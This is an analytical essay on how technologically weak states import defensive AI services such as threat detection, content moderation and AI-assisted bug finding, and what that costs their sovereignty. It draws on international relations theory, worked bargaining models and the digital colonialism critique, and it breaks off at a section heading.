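# Dependence on foreign AI for defence: what technologically weak states import and what it costs their sovereignty

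## Defensive AI services, the states that lack them, and the meanings of sovereignty

A defensive AI service is AI-based detection, content moderation or cyber security that one party runs or supplies to protect another. Governments want such services because criminals and hostile states now use AI to break into networks, run frauds and produce fake audio and video. Most governments cannot build the strongest services. Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, come almost entirely from American and Chinese companies. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, puts about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power in the United States, 15 per cent in China and roughly 10 per cent in all other countries.

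An importing state relies on a foreign government or firm for a defensive AI service. The supplier is the firm or agency that provides the service, and its home government is the one whose law binds it. An importing state may give up some autonomy, meaning its practical ability to decide, refuse, inspect and carry on without the supplier's consent. How much it gives up depends on what it imports and by which route.

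### Detection, moderation and security

Detection means noticing an intrusion, a fraud or a fake. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit organisation registered in the United States and the Netherlands, monitors the internet for hacked and vulnerable machines and sends free daily reports to the people responsible for them. In 2024 it sent reports to 201 national response teams, the units that handle a country's computer emergencies, covering 175 countries. It also passes on police findings. In November 2025 law enforcement agencies obtained databases from the criminals behind the Rhadamanthys malware, containing over 86 million stolen items from more than 525,000 infections, and Shadowserver shared parts of them so that defenders could clean the affected machines. This kind of monitoring does not need a frontier model, so the example illustrates how foreign detection reaches a state more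 than what AI adds.

*Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026) describes content moderation rules that India introduced in February 2026. Platforms must label synthetic media and take down illegal content within hours. Large platforms must also run automated tools to check whether posts are AI-generated and to catch material such as child sexual abuse imagery. In July the BBC reported that Instagram had allegedly run paid advertisements in India that led users to such imagery, which suggests that the advertisements had passed the review the law requires. Within a day the government ordered Meta, Instagram's owner, to disable the content and gave it a week to explain, but the government could not repair Meta's filter.

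Security here means finding and patching software flaws before an attacker uses them. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes this work in unusual detail. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, had tried AI code audits before but gave up on scaling them because of false alarms. In the newer method, the model writes and runs a test to trigger each suspected bug, which filters out those that cannot be reproduced. Mozilla ran many copies of the model in parallel, each on one file. Engineers then removed duplicates, ranked the findings and wrote the fixes, with more than 100 people contributing code. Firefox 150 fixed 271 bugs found by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, 180 of which were rated high severity. Across all methods, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month throughout 2025.

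Anyone with an up-to-date Firefox, in any country, got those fixes for free. But Mozilla stresses that such a pipeline has to fit the particular codebase. A tax office that runs its own software would need both access to a strong model and engineers who know the code.

### Five ways to import protection

The lightest way to import AI defence is to receive only finished outputs, such as an alert or a patch. The state hands over very little, since an outside monitor would see the infected machine even if nobody subscribed. It still needs people at home to read the alerts and act on them, and usually a funder abroad. Grants, donations and sponsors fund Shadowserver. According to its *News & Insights*, Britain's foreign ministry funded more detailed reports for Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand in 2023. Shadowserver credits Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, with making possible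 a 2026 project for public-service organisations in Central and Eastern Europe. The team that receives the alerts can also be abroad. According to Shadowserver's *Collaborative response to emerging critical RCE vulnerabilities in exposed edge devices*, 201 teams from 135 countries cover 175 countries and territories, so about forty seem to depend on a team based elsewhere.

A state can also use a hosted model, which runs on the supplier's computers. The state sends it a suspicious message, a video or some code and gets back a judgement. Many of the strongest models are available only this way. If the state also rents the surrounding cloud service, the operator runs the control plane, the software layer it uses to start, change, monitor and stop a customer's systems.

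A state can also buy a complete system, with the vendor's staff to install and run it. Song and colleagues describe China's Digital Silk Road programme as supplying cheap, ready-made AI infrastructure that embeds Chinese technology and standards deep in the buyer's networks.

A state can become dependent on foreign AI again even after downloading an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run on their own machines, though this looks like the cleanest way to avoid dependence. Singh and Sengupta (2025), two employees of the consulting firm Accenture, point out in *Sovereign AI* that a model can start out under national control and later become dependent through updates, retraining on user feedback and links to outside services. The pressure to accept these is probably strong in defence, because fraudsters change their methods and a filter that nobody updates gets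 worse.

The last way involves no purchase. A foreign platform moderates its own users, and the state accepts the result, as India does with Instagram. India can at least threaten a company with the loss of a huge market.

The five ways differ most in what leaves the country and in what remains after a cut-off, when the supplier or its home government ends or suspends the service. The table's entries are inferred from how each way operates.

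| Way of importing | What leaves the country | What remains after a cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finished outputs | Almost nothing new | Patches already installed; no fresh warnings |
| Hosted model | Everything submitted for checking | Past answers only |
| Complete system with vendor's staff | Whatever the contract and the staff's access allow | The equipment, until it needs repair or an update |
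| Open-weight model run locally | Nothing, if the machines are at home | The model as it stood, slowly ageing |
| Platform moderating its own users | Nothing extra; the platform already holds the posts | No moderation, or no platform |

### What makes a state technologically weak

A technologically weak state cannot build or run its own advanced AI at the scale its defence needs. It may lack computing power, skilled staff, money, or data in its own languages, and these shortages make one another worse.

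Song and colleagues report that only 32 countries host data centres built for AI, which leaves around 160 dependent on foreign infrastructure. Even the figure of 32 overstates how many countries are independent, because a country may host data centres that it does not control. Malaysia, for example, hosts centres belonging to Amazon Web Services and China's Alibaba.

Singh and Sengupta put the way data and computing power interact into a formula. Let D and C stand for a country's capacity in data and in computing, each between 0 and 1, and let x be its spending on models. Its control over models is then

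M = min{1, 1 − e^(−ax) + θDC}

where a measures how much each unit of spending achieves and θ how strongly data and computing power reinforce each other. The exponential gives diminishing returns to money. The last term is a product, so a shortage of one thing wastes the other: capacities of 0.8 and 0.1 give DC = 0.08, while 0.45 and 0.45, with the same total, give about 0.20. A country with a fine archive of its own language and hardly any computers gets little out of the archive. This only states the claim precisely; it is no test of it.

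Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, sort countries by how many layers of the AI "stack" they lead in, from minerals and energy through chips and data centres to models and regulation. The United States, China and the European Union lead in most layers, India, Japan and Britain in several, and countries such as Canada and Singapore in one or two. They conclude that self-sufficiency across the whole stack is infeasible for almost any country. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft fund the Brookings Institution, which published the report, and would benefit if customers believed this, but the figures on computing power also support the conclusion.

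A rich middle power therefore mainly lacks the most advanced AI. It can hire specialists, pay two suppliers at once, run a good open-weight model, and bargain with its capital, energy or large market. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) holds that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but that a group of them can keep a real choice. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) likewise argues that middle powers are stronger together.

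A small island state may be short of everything at once, with only a handful of security staff and a language that few outsiders have recorded. It has little bargaining power, but it also has few networks to watch, so a donor or a friendly government can cover it cheaply. Singapore is a small island too, yet its government developed SEA-LION, a family of language models that reportedly handles Indonesian languages better than the leading corporate models (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026, *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*). The poorest states may feel the shortage of people before the shortage of chips. Shadowserver (2026) attributes West Africa's exposure to institutional and operational gaps, and a team that cannot work through its existing alerts will not benefit from more.

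### Krasner's four senses of sovereignty

Whether a state loses sovereignty by importing protection depends on what sovereignty means. In *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, the political scientist Stephen Krasner (2001) distinguishes four meanings of the term. Interdependence sovereignty is a state's ability to control what crosses its borders. Domestic sovereignty concerns the authorities inside the state and how effectively they regulate behaviour. Vattelian sovereignty, which many writers call Westphalian, means that no outside body holds authority within the state. It is named after Emmerich de Vattel, an eighteenth-century Swiss jurist. International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states as an equal that can sign agreements.

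Krasner calls sovereignty "a basket of goods that do not necessarily go together." Somalia in the late 1990s could not police its borders, but it could keep its Vattelian sovereignty as long as no outsider tried to shape its government. Krasner's *Recognition: Organized Hypocrisy Once Again* (2013) notes that members of the European Union, by contrast, used their legal standing to sign treaties that limit their autonomy, and that other states still recognise them.

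The closest precedent for imported defence is in the Solomon Islands, whose government delegated security and law enforcement in 2003 to a regional mission led by Australia and New Zealand. Krasner and Risse (2014), in *External Actors, State-Building, and Service Provision in Areas of Limited Statehood*, class this as deep delegation because foreigners held official posts and were not subject to national law. The delegation reduced Vattelian sovereignty in order to raise domestic sovereignty, since the state could not keep order by itself. Krasner and Risse compare it with a shallower arrangement in Guatemala, where an international commission could investigate major crimes but had to bring prosecutions to a Guatemalan official.

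A similar distinction applies to AI services. A foreign system that flags suspicious accounts for a local officer resembles the Guatemalan commission, while one that blocks accounts by itself, under settings that only the vendor can change, is closer to the Solomon Islands mission. Both could strengthen the state's control of fraud at home, but the second transfers more authority abroad.

India's trouble with Instagram is a different combination, because India has undisputed authority to ban the material but lacks control over the privately run systems that enforce the ban. Huynh argues that hosting both American and Chinese data centres strengthens Malaysia's interdependence sovereignty, because the country keeps an alternative if either power threatens to cut access. It weakens Malaysia's Westphalian sovereignty, because it exposes the country to foreign law. The US CLOUD Act requires American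 providers to disclose data they control, wherever they store it, and China's National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese firms to cooperate with state intelligence work. The argument about keeping an alternative is good, but "interdependence sovereignty" seems the wrong label. Having two suppliers helps Malaysia refuse either power's demands, which is nearer to autonomy, but does not help it control what crosses its borders.

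These distinctions matter because firms now sell "sovereign" clouds and models, and Yew and colleagues warn that the sellers may end up defining the word. A cloud that keeps data inside the country can improve the state's control over what crosses its border without reducing the power that the provider's home government has over the provider. Drawing on research in Kenya, Jani (2026) argues in *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* that projects promoted as digital sovereignty can even deepen dependence.

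### Five costs, and the cost of going undefended

Importing can cost a state something in five ways.

- Cut-off. The 2026 restrictions on AI models for cyber defence made this worry concrete. Allas (2026), in *AI and sovereignty*, replies that alternatives usually exist, and cites a McKinsey Global Institute finding that other supplier countries exist for three-quarters of concentrated trade. That figure covers trade in general, and the choice of frontier models is much narrower.
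- Foreign access to data, whether through laws like the two that reach into Malaysia's data centres or through a vendor's own staff.
- Foreign rules. OpenAI's GPT-4 described the Dokdo islets as disputed between Japan and South Korea, which contradicts the South Korean government's position and, Yew and colleagues report, spurred Korean work on national models. A moderation system carries judgements of the same sort about what counts as extremism or insult.
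- Political concessions. Song and colleagues give the case of the United Arab Emirates, which accepted export controls and limits on collaboration with China in return for secure access to American computing power.
- Loss of local skill and money. Fees go abroad and local staff never learn the work. This feeds lock-in, where changing supplier costs so much that the buyer stays on worse terms.

These drawbacks must be weighed against the harm of having a poor defence or none. In West Africa, cybercrime makes up more than 30 per cent of all reported crime, according to Shadowserver. The share depends on what victims report and how police classify it, but it suggests a substantial problem. In his foreword to the paper by Song and colleagues, Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, calls failure to get and use the best AI systems one of the greatest threats to sovereignty today. This is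 more an argument than a measurement, but Krasner's distinctions give it some support, because a government that cannot stop foreign gangs from robbing its citizens has already lost some domestic and interdependence sovereignty, even if it depends on no foreign supplier.

Lacking defensive AI may also do a state more harm as other countries defend themselves better. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, mainly because attackers could use them against users who are slow to update. In 2026 it released a sample early because it judged that other software makers needed to see what AI models could now find.

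## Theory: why a weak state might trade autonomy for protection

Scholars have studied the bargain facing a government that weighs these costs against the harm of a poor defence since the 1940s, though they had oil, bank transfers and military bases in mind. They largely agree that dependence gives power to whichever side depends less, but disagree about how much of that power it can use.

### Dependence as a source of power

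The economist Albert Hirschman made the basic argument in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), drawing on Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours. Trade strengthens a state through a "supply effect", because imports make it richer and better armed, and an "influence effect", because it can threaten to stop trading with partners that depend on the trade. By the late 1930s Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than two per cent of Germany's, so stopping that trade would have done far more damage to Bulgaria than to Germany.

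In Hirschman's analysis, a state's influence over a trading partner depends on how much the partner gains from the trade, how long and painful it would be to find a substitute, and how many people in the partner country have a stake in keeping the trade going. Germany often paid its neighbours more than the world price, so they had more to lose if the trade stopped. A cheap or free defensive AI service gives its supplier the same kind of influence, whether or not anyone intends it.

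States can also use trade to protect themselves from influence. Barry Eichengreen, an economist writing on interest.co.nz, sees Hirschman's supply effect today in countries that stockpile rare earths, make more of their own semiconductors and move trade towards friendly partners.

Keohane and Nye (2012) argue in *Power and interdependence*, first published in 1977, that interdependence always restricts autonomy. Nobody can say in advance whether the benefits outweigh this loss, because that depends partly on what the parties value. Asymmetry creates power because the side that depends less can use the relationship in bargaining, sometimes over unrelated issues. They add that pure dependence is rare. For example, India needs Meta to moderate Instagram, but Meta also wants Indian users.

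A state depends on an import to the extent that losing it would do harm, and the price may not reflect that harm. A country that imports all its oil depends on a steady supply far more than a country that spends the same amount on furs and perfume. Similarly, a ministry may pay very little for a security service and still depend on it heavily.

Keohane and Nye also distinguish sensitivity, the harm a change does before a state can adjust its policies, from vulnerability, the harm that remains after it has adjusted. A state that loses a foreign fraud filter is sensitive if its fraud losses jump that week, and vulnerable if it still has nothing comparable a year later. An open-weight model that engineers could install within a month would not prevent the first week's losses but would remove much of the vulnerability.

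### Security in exchange for autonomy

The political scientist James Morrow argued in a 1991 article that the two sides of an asymmetric military alliance want different things, so the weaker state gains security and the stronger gains autonomy. This would explain why a great power might want an ally with hardly any army. The traditional view, that states ally to combine their armies against a common threat, leaves that unclear.

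According to Miyaoka's *A Review of the Autonomy-Security Trade-off Model*, Morrow used "security" to mean the ability to preserve arrangements a state likes, and "autonomy" to mean the freedom to pursue changes it wants. In exchange for security, a weak ally might host military bases or let the strong ally influence its foreign and domestic policy. Morrow's concept of autonomy concerns foreign policy more than independence from a supplier. But a supplier's home government gains something similar to the strong ally's influence when it gets data, or a say over what another country's filters block.

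Morrow tested the theory on 164 alliances formed between 1815 and 1965 and found that asymmetric ones lasted longer on average. He argues that this is because the strong ally never wanted the weak one's army, so changes in that army do not threaten the alliance. If the same holds for imported AI, a weak state that trains a few dozen more engineers would be unlikely to get better terms, because the supplier did not make the deal to gain its engineers.

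Japan fits this theory only in part. Miyaoka shows that Japan's military spending has mostly risen since the 1960s and that its forces have taken on wider duties alongside American forces, so Japan, the weaker ally, came to supply security too. Yet the area of the American bases changed little between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s. The bases also protect Japan, whose government regards them as a tripwire that would draw the United States into any war there.

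Shared attack data may work like those bases. When a ministry lets a foreign firm see its network traffic, the firm learns about the ministry and also gets better at protecting it. Because the concession is partly the same thing as the protection, the ministry will find it hard to bargain for protection without making the concession.

Later studies of alliances are broadly consistent with the exchange Morrow describes. Turney (2017), in a doctoral thesis on alliance treaties, argues that the major power extends the reach of its foreign policy while the minor power gains security guarantees. According to *With or without you* (2025), an article on junior allies, states that accept this trade still try to limit their dependence on the protector.

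In *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009), the political scientist David Lake compares the relationship between a dominant state and weaker ones to a social contract. The weaker states accept the dominant state's right to give certain commands because they value the order it provides. Lake measures American authority over a country partly by how many American troops it hosts and how few alliances it has independently of the United States. Countries under more of this authority spend a smaller share of their income on defence. The saving is part of the bargain's appeal, but it also leaves a state less able to defend itself if the protection ends.

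The contract also constrains the protector. Other states may stop complying if it oversteps, so it has to show restraint in ways they can see.

Residual control, a concept from Lake's earlier work that applies well to software, is the right to decide whatever an agreement leaves open. No contract can list the frauds that will appear next year. If the vendor alone decides how a filter treats a new kind of message, the vendor has residual control, even if the contract names the state as the system's owner.

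### Hubs that can watch or exclude

Hirschman, Morrow and Lake mostly analyse relations between pairs of states. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, look at whole networks. They argue that networks tend to develop a few hubs, because newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections and a service with more users is often worth more to each of them. Businesses build hubs for efficiency and profit, but a government with legal power over a hub can collect the information that passes through it or keep others from using it. Farrell and Newman call these the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect.

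Their main example is SWIFT, the system that banks use to send each other payment instructions. European and American banks set it up in the 1970s as a cooperative near Brussels because they worried about depending on a messaging system that a single New York bank had developed. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and nearly every bank had come to depend on it. The United States and its allies, when they agreed, could both obtain its data and shut others out.

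A government with jurisdiction over a hub also needs laws and agencies that let it use that power. In 2019 Farrell and Newman judged that the United States could watch internet communications but lacked the domestic institutions to cut other states off. Export controls filled that gap, at least for frontier models, in the cut-off of June 2026.

Farrell and Newman exempt from their argument markets that have many suppliers and need no shared infrastructure. Ordinary spam filtering is probably close to such a market, since buyers can choose among many sellers. But frontier models that find software flaws come from a few firms in two countries. Attack detection may also become concentrated in hubs, because a firm that watches more networks sees new attacks sooner and so attracts more customers.

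### A worked bargain

Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose attacks cost an undefended state 100 a year. Its own defence costs 10 and stops 40 per cent of the damage. An imported service costs 5 and stops 80 per cent, but if the service is cut off, the state can stop only 20 per cent because it no longer has a working defence of its own.

| Choice | Yearly cost | Remaining damage | Total |
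| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Home defence | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Imported service, running | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Imported service, after a cut-off | 5 | 80 | 85 |

Let q be the probability of a cut-off in a given year, and let A be what the supplier's demands cost the state, in the same units. A cut-off adds 60 to the total, so the imported service costs 25 + 60q + A on average. It beats home defence when

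A + 60q < 45

If the supplier asks for no concessions, the state does better by importing as long as q is below 0.75, so even an unreliable service can be worth having when the home defence is this weak. If q is 0.1, the state gains from any deal in which it loses less than 39 from the concessions.

A sole supplier can therefore ask for almost 39. The state would be slightly better off than with its own defence, but nearly all the benefit would go to the supplier. Keohane and Nye warn that the size of a joint gain does not determine who gets it.

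Now suppose a rival offers a somewhat worse service that also costs 5 but stops 70 per cent and demands nothing. With the same risk of a cut-off, and the same 20 per cent afterwards, it costs the state 35 + 50q, or 40 when q is 0.1. The better service costs 31 plus A, so its supplier can now demand an A of no more than 9. The rival's offer lowers this limit even if the state buys nothing from the rival.

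A second supplier has to answer to a different government if it is to reduce the concessions that the first supplier's government can demand. Two American firms may compete on price, but a demand from Washington would reach the customers of both. The second government may also have demands of its own.

Local staff offer another kind of protection against a cut-off. Suppose a small team costing k a year could keep the state's defence at 40 per cent after a cut-off, instead of 20. The team saves 20 whenever a cut-off happens, so if the yearly chance of a cut-off is q, the team is worth hiring when k is below 20q. If q is 0.1, the team is justified only if it costs less than 2 a year.

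This understates the team's value, because the supplier may also threaten a cut-off to win new concessions once the state relies on the service. The state loses 60 in a cut-off without the team and 40 with it. If the supplier could extract concessions worth a quarter of that loss, the team would save another 5 a year and would be worth having at any cost up to 7. Keeping the entire home defence running, at 10 a year, would still not be worthwhile unless q rose above 0.25.

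The calculation so far treats cut-offs as random. But governments use chokepoints in disputes, when a state should also expect more attacks. Suppose that attacks would do twice as much damage in a cut-off year. This would hurt home defence too, but it would hurt the imported service more, and the condition for importing becomes A + 80q < 45. With no concessions, importing is now better only if q is below about 0.56.

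The weakest step is putting a number on A. A clause that gives a foreign agency access to data may make no difference for years and then matter a great deal. The example also takes the state's poor home defence as given, whereas critics who see these arrangements as digital colonialism ask why the state is so weak.

### When defenders give up

The worked example of the bargain has one state making one decision. Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic commitments shape collective cybersecurity under AI inequality*, model many defenders who copy one another. Their model helps to explain why a whole population may stay badly protected even when good tools exist.

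In their basic game an attacker chooses whether to attack and a defender chooses whether to defend. Let c be the cost of defence, p the probability that it works, b the benefit of not being breached, and w the value of what an attack destroys. A defender who does nothing and comes under attack gets −w. One who defends gets −c + pb − (1 − p)w. Doing nothing is therefore better when

c > p(b + w)

An attacked defender gives up when defence costs more than its probability of success (p) times the sum of the benefit (b) and the asset value (w). In one of the paper's settings, p is 0.09, b is 0.37 and w is 0.43, so defence is worth about 0.07 but costs 0.34, and defenders give up. In another, p is 0.26, b is 0.79 and w is 0.98, so defence is worth about 0.46 and costs 0.20, and defenders keep it up. Attacks continue even in the second setting because an attacker still expects to gain more than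 an attack costs.

Bashir and colleagues then let defenders choose between strong, expensive AI tools and weak, cheap ones. Defenders tend to copy whoever is doing better, so the weak tools spread when the strong ones cost too much. The researchers add a few committed defenders, such as government agencies, who always use the strong tools, and in some runs a subsidy covers these defenders' costs.

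The simulations covered 10,000 games with random parameters and 100 defenders each, and focused on games in which attacking a strong defender gains the attacker less than attacking a weak one. The rate of successful attacks was 0.134 with no committed defenders and 0.108 with six. When the six received a subsidy, it fell to 0.088, about the same as the 0.091 when all 100 were committed. Results varied widely between games, so the small gap between 0.088 and 0.091 means little. Attempted attacks barely fell, from 0.393 to 0.360, so the gain came mostly from a larger share of attacks failing.

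The subsidy works by raising the average payoff that other defenders see from strong defence, even though any defender who copies a subsidised one pays the full cost. This assumption is debatable, because a real ministry would probably notice that it was not getting the grant. In the paper's baseline case, strong defence under attack is worth 0.165 and weak defence 0.188, a gap of about 0.022. Each subsidised defender adds 0.0041 to the apparent value of strong defence, so closing the gap takes six, the same threshold the paper reports. A wider gap would require more.

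With ten committed defenders, the subsidy raises defenders' average welfare from 0.274 to 0.315. This gain of 0.041 is just the subsidy itself, since ten subsidies of 0.41 each, spread over 100 defenders, also come to 0.041. The calculation leaves out whoever pays for the subsidy. A weak state with a foreign donor still gains, but the donor may want something in return.

Bashir and colleagues model organisations rather than states. Players in their games lose no sovereignty by accepting strong protection, and attackers do not adapt. A concession could be added to the model as an extra cost, A, so that a state would refuse protection when c + A > p(b + w), where c is the cost of protection and p(b + w) is its value. In the setting where defence is worth 0.46 and costs 0.20, an attacked state would go without it if the concessions cost more than 0.26. A subsidy with such conditions could therefore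 lead a state to refuse the protection it was meant to encourage.

### Whether suppliers' interests protect the customer

If these theories are right, the states with the widest gap between the protection they can produce and the protection they can import would import the most and, where they have only one possible supplier, concede the most. States that could turn to a supplier under another government would get better terms. Importers would let their own capacity shrink unless they were strong enough to hedge. Suppliers' home governments would use their position to monitor importers more often than to cut them off, because monitoring is quiet and loses no customers. Evidence against the theories would include a sole supplier that asked for nothing over many years, or a state that refused a cheap and effective service. The refusal would count only if someone had measured the state's concern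 for autonomy separately, since any refusal could otherwise be explained afterwards by assuming that this concern was strong.

One objection is that suppliers will not abuse their position because they need customers and a good reputation. Farrell and Newman trace a version of this objection to Keohane and Nye, who expected the world to have several hubs and the imbalances between states to shrink as others filled the gaps. Nye later argued that states whose systems are entangled hesitate to attack each other because they would also hurt themselves. *Trade and asymmetric alliances* presents evidence that strong states protect weak ones partly to safeguard their own trade with them. Farrell and Newman reply that hubs reinforce themselves in the short to medium term, so the imbalance lasts.

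The worked bargain gives some idea of what a supplier's reputation is worth. Suppose a supplier cuts off one state, and others in the same position raise their estimate of their own risk from 0.1 to 0.3. The most each would concede falls from 39 to 27. If the supplier has twenty such customers, it loses up to 240 in possible concessions, far more than it could have won from the state it cut off. So even a sole supplier has a reason to behave well, provided the other customers see themselves as being in that state's position. They may not if it was under sanctions or at war.

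A supplier's concern for its reputation gives less protection to customers that have no alternative. In the example, importers with no other supplier are still better off staying when the risk is 0.3, as long as the supplier demands less than 27. A single small state's business also matters little in itself to the supplier, just as Bulgaria's trade mattered little to Germany.

The objection also treats the firm and its home government as one actor. A firm loses revenue and trust when customers leave. The government that orders a cut-off may care more about a war or a rival power, and the firm bears much of the commercial loss. Lake's account suggests that governments also risk a loss, since other states may stop accepting a protector's authority, but that loss can take years to appear. A firm's promise never to cut a customer off therefore gives little protection if its home government orders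 it to do so.

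## The digital colonialism critique and its critics

Theories of dependence and alliance start from a state that is already weak. Writers on digital colonialism argue that imported technology is a large part of what keeps such a state weak. The worked bargain included a little of this effect, because importing weakened the state's own defence. These writers go further, claiming that a state that keeps importing will never build a good defence of its own.

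### From ownership to dependence

Using South Africa as a case study, Kwet (2019) argued in *Digital colonialism* that American multinationals control the digital world's software, hardware and network connections. This control lets them collect rent and personal data, and it helps Western intelligence agencies, which work with the firms, to watch people abroad.

Couldry and Mejias (2019), in *Making data colonialism liveable*, start from data instead of ownership. They argue that historic colonialism took land and resources and then made the taking look normal, and that firms now do the same with the details of people's lives. They mean this literally, not as a metaphor. They also reject the slogan that data is the new oil, because treating data as a natural resource hides a choice that companies make. Oil is in the ground whether or not anyone drills for it, but a person's journeys and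 friendships become data only when a company sets up a system to record them.

Birhane (2020), in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, adds that imported AI can fit African needs poorly. Western firms build it around Western ideas of what counts as a problem, and Africans import it with little scrutiny. Birhane does not reject AI, or even Western AI, and praises a model from a Kenyan researcher's team that detects disease in cassava plants.

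None of these texts sets out the whole argument in one place. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A few foreign firms own the software, hardware and networks that a weaker country relies on.
2. Ownership lets them take rent and data from people who cannot realistically refuse.
3. Their systems carry the owners' own categories and priorities, which often fit local conditions badly.
4. Imports crowd out local products and skills, so the dependence renews itself.
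5. When outsiders own the infrastructure, take the resources, set the rules and keep the weaker side dependent, the relationship is colonial, even without an army.

The conclusion is that importing digital technology on these terms is a form of colonialism. The first four premises are factual claims, but the fifth is about what "colonialism" means, and a reader can reject it while accepting the rest. A ministry that cannot change its own fraud filter has the same problem whether or not the arrangement is called colonialism.

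The writers disagree about who is to blame and what to do. Kwet blames the United States and wants technology that people control directly. Couldry and Mejias list Alibaba and Baidu alongside Google, and think that only society-wide regulation can help. Birhane wants tools that start from the needs of local communities.

A later essay by Kwet, also called *Digital colonialism*, supports the first premise with figures on the world's 2,000 largest listed companies. Among these, American firms take 76 per cent of the profits in software and services, and Chinese firms take 10 per cent. Profit shares don't show who can alter a particular ministry's filter, however. Ownership also looks more divided from inside Africa. According to Jani, Chinese firms such as Transsion dominate the mass market for phones there, while the continent depends on American operating systems, above all Google's Android.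 Kwet grants that Chinese companies hold large shares abroad in 5G equipment and security cameras. Both matter a good deal for defence, so "US empire" describes this part of the market poorly.

### Telemetry, threat definitions and training

The critique mostly concerns social media, lending apps and schools. Three parts of it carry over to defensive AI services.

Security products send their vendors telemetry, which is a log of the programs that ran, the addresses a machine contacted and the files that looked odd. Kwet argues that firms with more data pull ahead in AI services generally, and attack detection may likewise concentrate in a few hubs. Couldry and Mejias count security companies such as Palantir and Axon among the firms that depend on data. But customers who send telemetry get some of its value back as better protection, which is less obviously true of people whose browsing history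 helps a firm sell advertisements.

How much a state gets back for its data probably depends on the kind of data. The same malware attacks machines in many countries, so a log from Ghana can help to protect a bank in Canada. Local-language content is less useful elsewhere. Suppose a vendor has 50 million labelled messages in English and 20,000 in a small language. Another 20,000 in the small language would double its data in that language but add only 0.04 per cent to its total. The vendor needs this data mainly to serve the state that supplies it.

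One remedy from this literature would conflict with the needs of defence. Couldry and Mejias discuss "semantic discontinuity", the legal scholar Julie Cohen's proposal to limit the combining of separate data sets. Fraud detection often depends on combining them. A strange login at a bank and a strange call on a phone network may each look harmless until someone links them.

Birhane writes about imported definitions of threats. At a 2019 technology conference in Tangier, a United Nations counter-terrorism official spoke about online terrorism and dealt only with Islamic groups. Birhane calls this picture harmful and unrealistic, and points to attacks by white supremacists in the United States. Those attacks are weak evidence about the threats that African states face, and groups such as Boko Haram and al-Shabaab have killed many thousands of Africans. Birhane's other example is Vumacam, a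 camera network in Johannesburg whose software flags "unusual behaviour". The people it flags are mostly black, and often manual workers such as builders. This example supports the argument better, but Birhane takes it from Kwet's journalism, so the two writers are not independent sources for it. Vumacam is also a South African company, so local ownership did not prevent the bias.

A medical comparison in the same paper may suit defence better. Mammograms reduce breast cancer deaths in rich countries but, according to a study that Birhane cites, would not do so effectively in sub-Saharan Africa, where patients are younger, arrive with more advanced disease and have fewer treatments. Software that flags faulty machines has the same weakness in a defence ministry that has nobody to repair them.

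Training is the third. Microsoft has contracts with at least five of South Africa's nine provincial education departments. Kwet reports that it also employs many trainers who teach teachers to use its software. Children who grow up with one company's programs may later prefer to build on them. A security team that has learned only one vendor's system is in a similar position, and the cost of retraining the team is a large part of lock-in.

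The evidence that imports crowd out local products is weaker. Birhane reports that Nigeria imports 90 per cent of the software it uses and that its own programmers mostly write add-ons. The figure comes from an advocacy group's web page. Even if it is right, it does not show that imports caused the shortage of local products, because a country with few software firms will import software whatever the suppliers do.

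### What oil states won, and what firms sell now

Yew and colleagues compare the sale of "sovereign AI" with the oil business in the twentieth-century Middle East, where Western companies held concessions that gave them exclusive rights over land. The Anglo-Persian Oil Company, now BP, responded to disputes in Iran with royalty formulas so technical that they kept the question of who should control the oil out of the discussion. Aramco, then an American company in Saudi Arabia, called its business a partnership and hired historians to present it that way.

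In 1962 a United Nations resolution declared that peoples have permanent sovereignty over their natural wealth, and in the 1970s new kinds of contract replaced the oil concessions. The producing states won formal ownership and began to coordinate how much they pumped. Western governments felt their own sovereignty was threatened. But the producers gained much less control over the work itself. They could see little of how the companies operated, local staff had learned to run particular vendors' machines, and most engineering and research stayed abroad.

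AI companies now use the nationalisers' argument to sell their products. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip-maker NVIDIA, tells governments that every country should own the production of its own intelligence. He adds that a country should not export its data for others to refine and sell back, much as Iranians once complained about their oil. Cloud companies make a similar argument when they sell "sovereign" storage. NVIDIA's guide to building sovereign models relies heavily on its own software, NeMo. A licence to run NeMo in production starts at 4,500 dollars a year for each NVIDIA chip, so a state with 1,000 chips would pay 4.5 million dollars a year before paying for electricity or staff.

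Yew and colleagues suggest that buyers measure how much technology a deal transfers. After Saudi Arabia nationalised Aramco, the company began scoring its suppliers on local salaries, training and research. A state buying a fraud filter could do the same and ask whether the training would be useful with another vendor's product.

They also accept that the analogy has limits. AI companies offer a resource rather than coming to take one, as oil companies did. A country can also, in principle, produce AI anywhere it has power and chips, whereas oil is found only in certain places.

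The comparison with oil fits defence less well in two further ways. A government that took over an oilfield had the wells and could hire engineers to run them, but one that seized the local office of a firm supplying a hosted fraud filter would not get the filter, which runs on servers elsewhere. Oil companies also sank money into the host's territory and then had a lot to lose there. With a hosted service, the state makes most of the unrecoverable investment, by connecting its systems and training its staff, and the supplier can leave at little expense. In this respect the oil comparison understates the dependence.

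Comparing data to exported oil overstates the loss, because a ministry that sends its logs abroad still has them. It may lose secrecy or bargaining power, but it can use the same logs to train its own filter.

### Consent, conquest and middlemen

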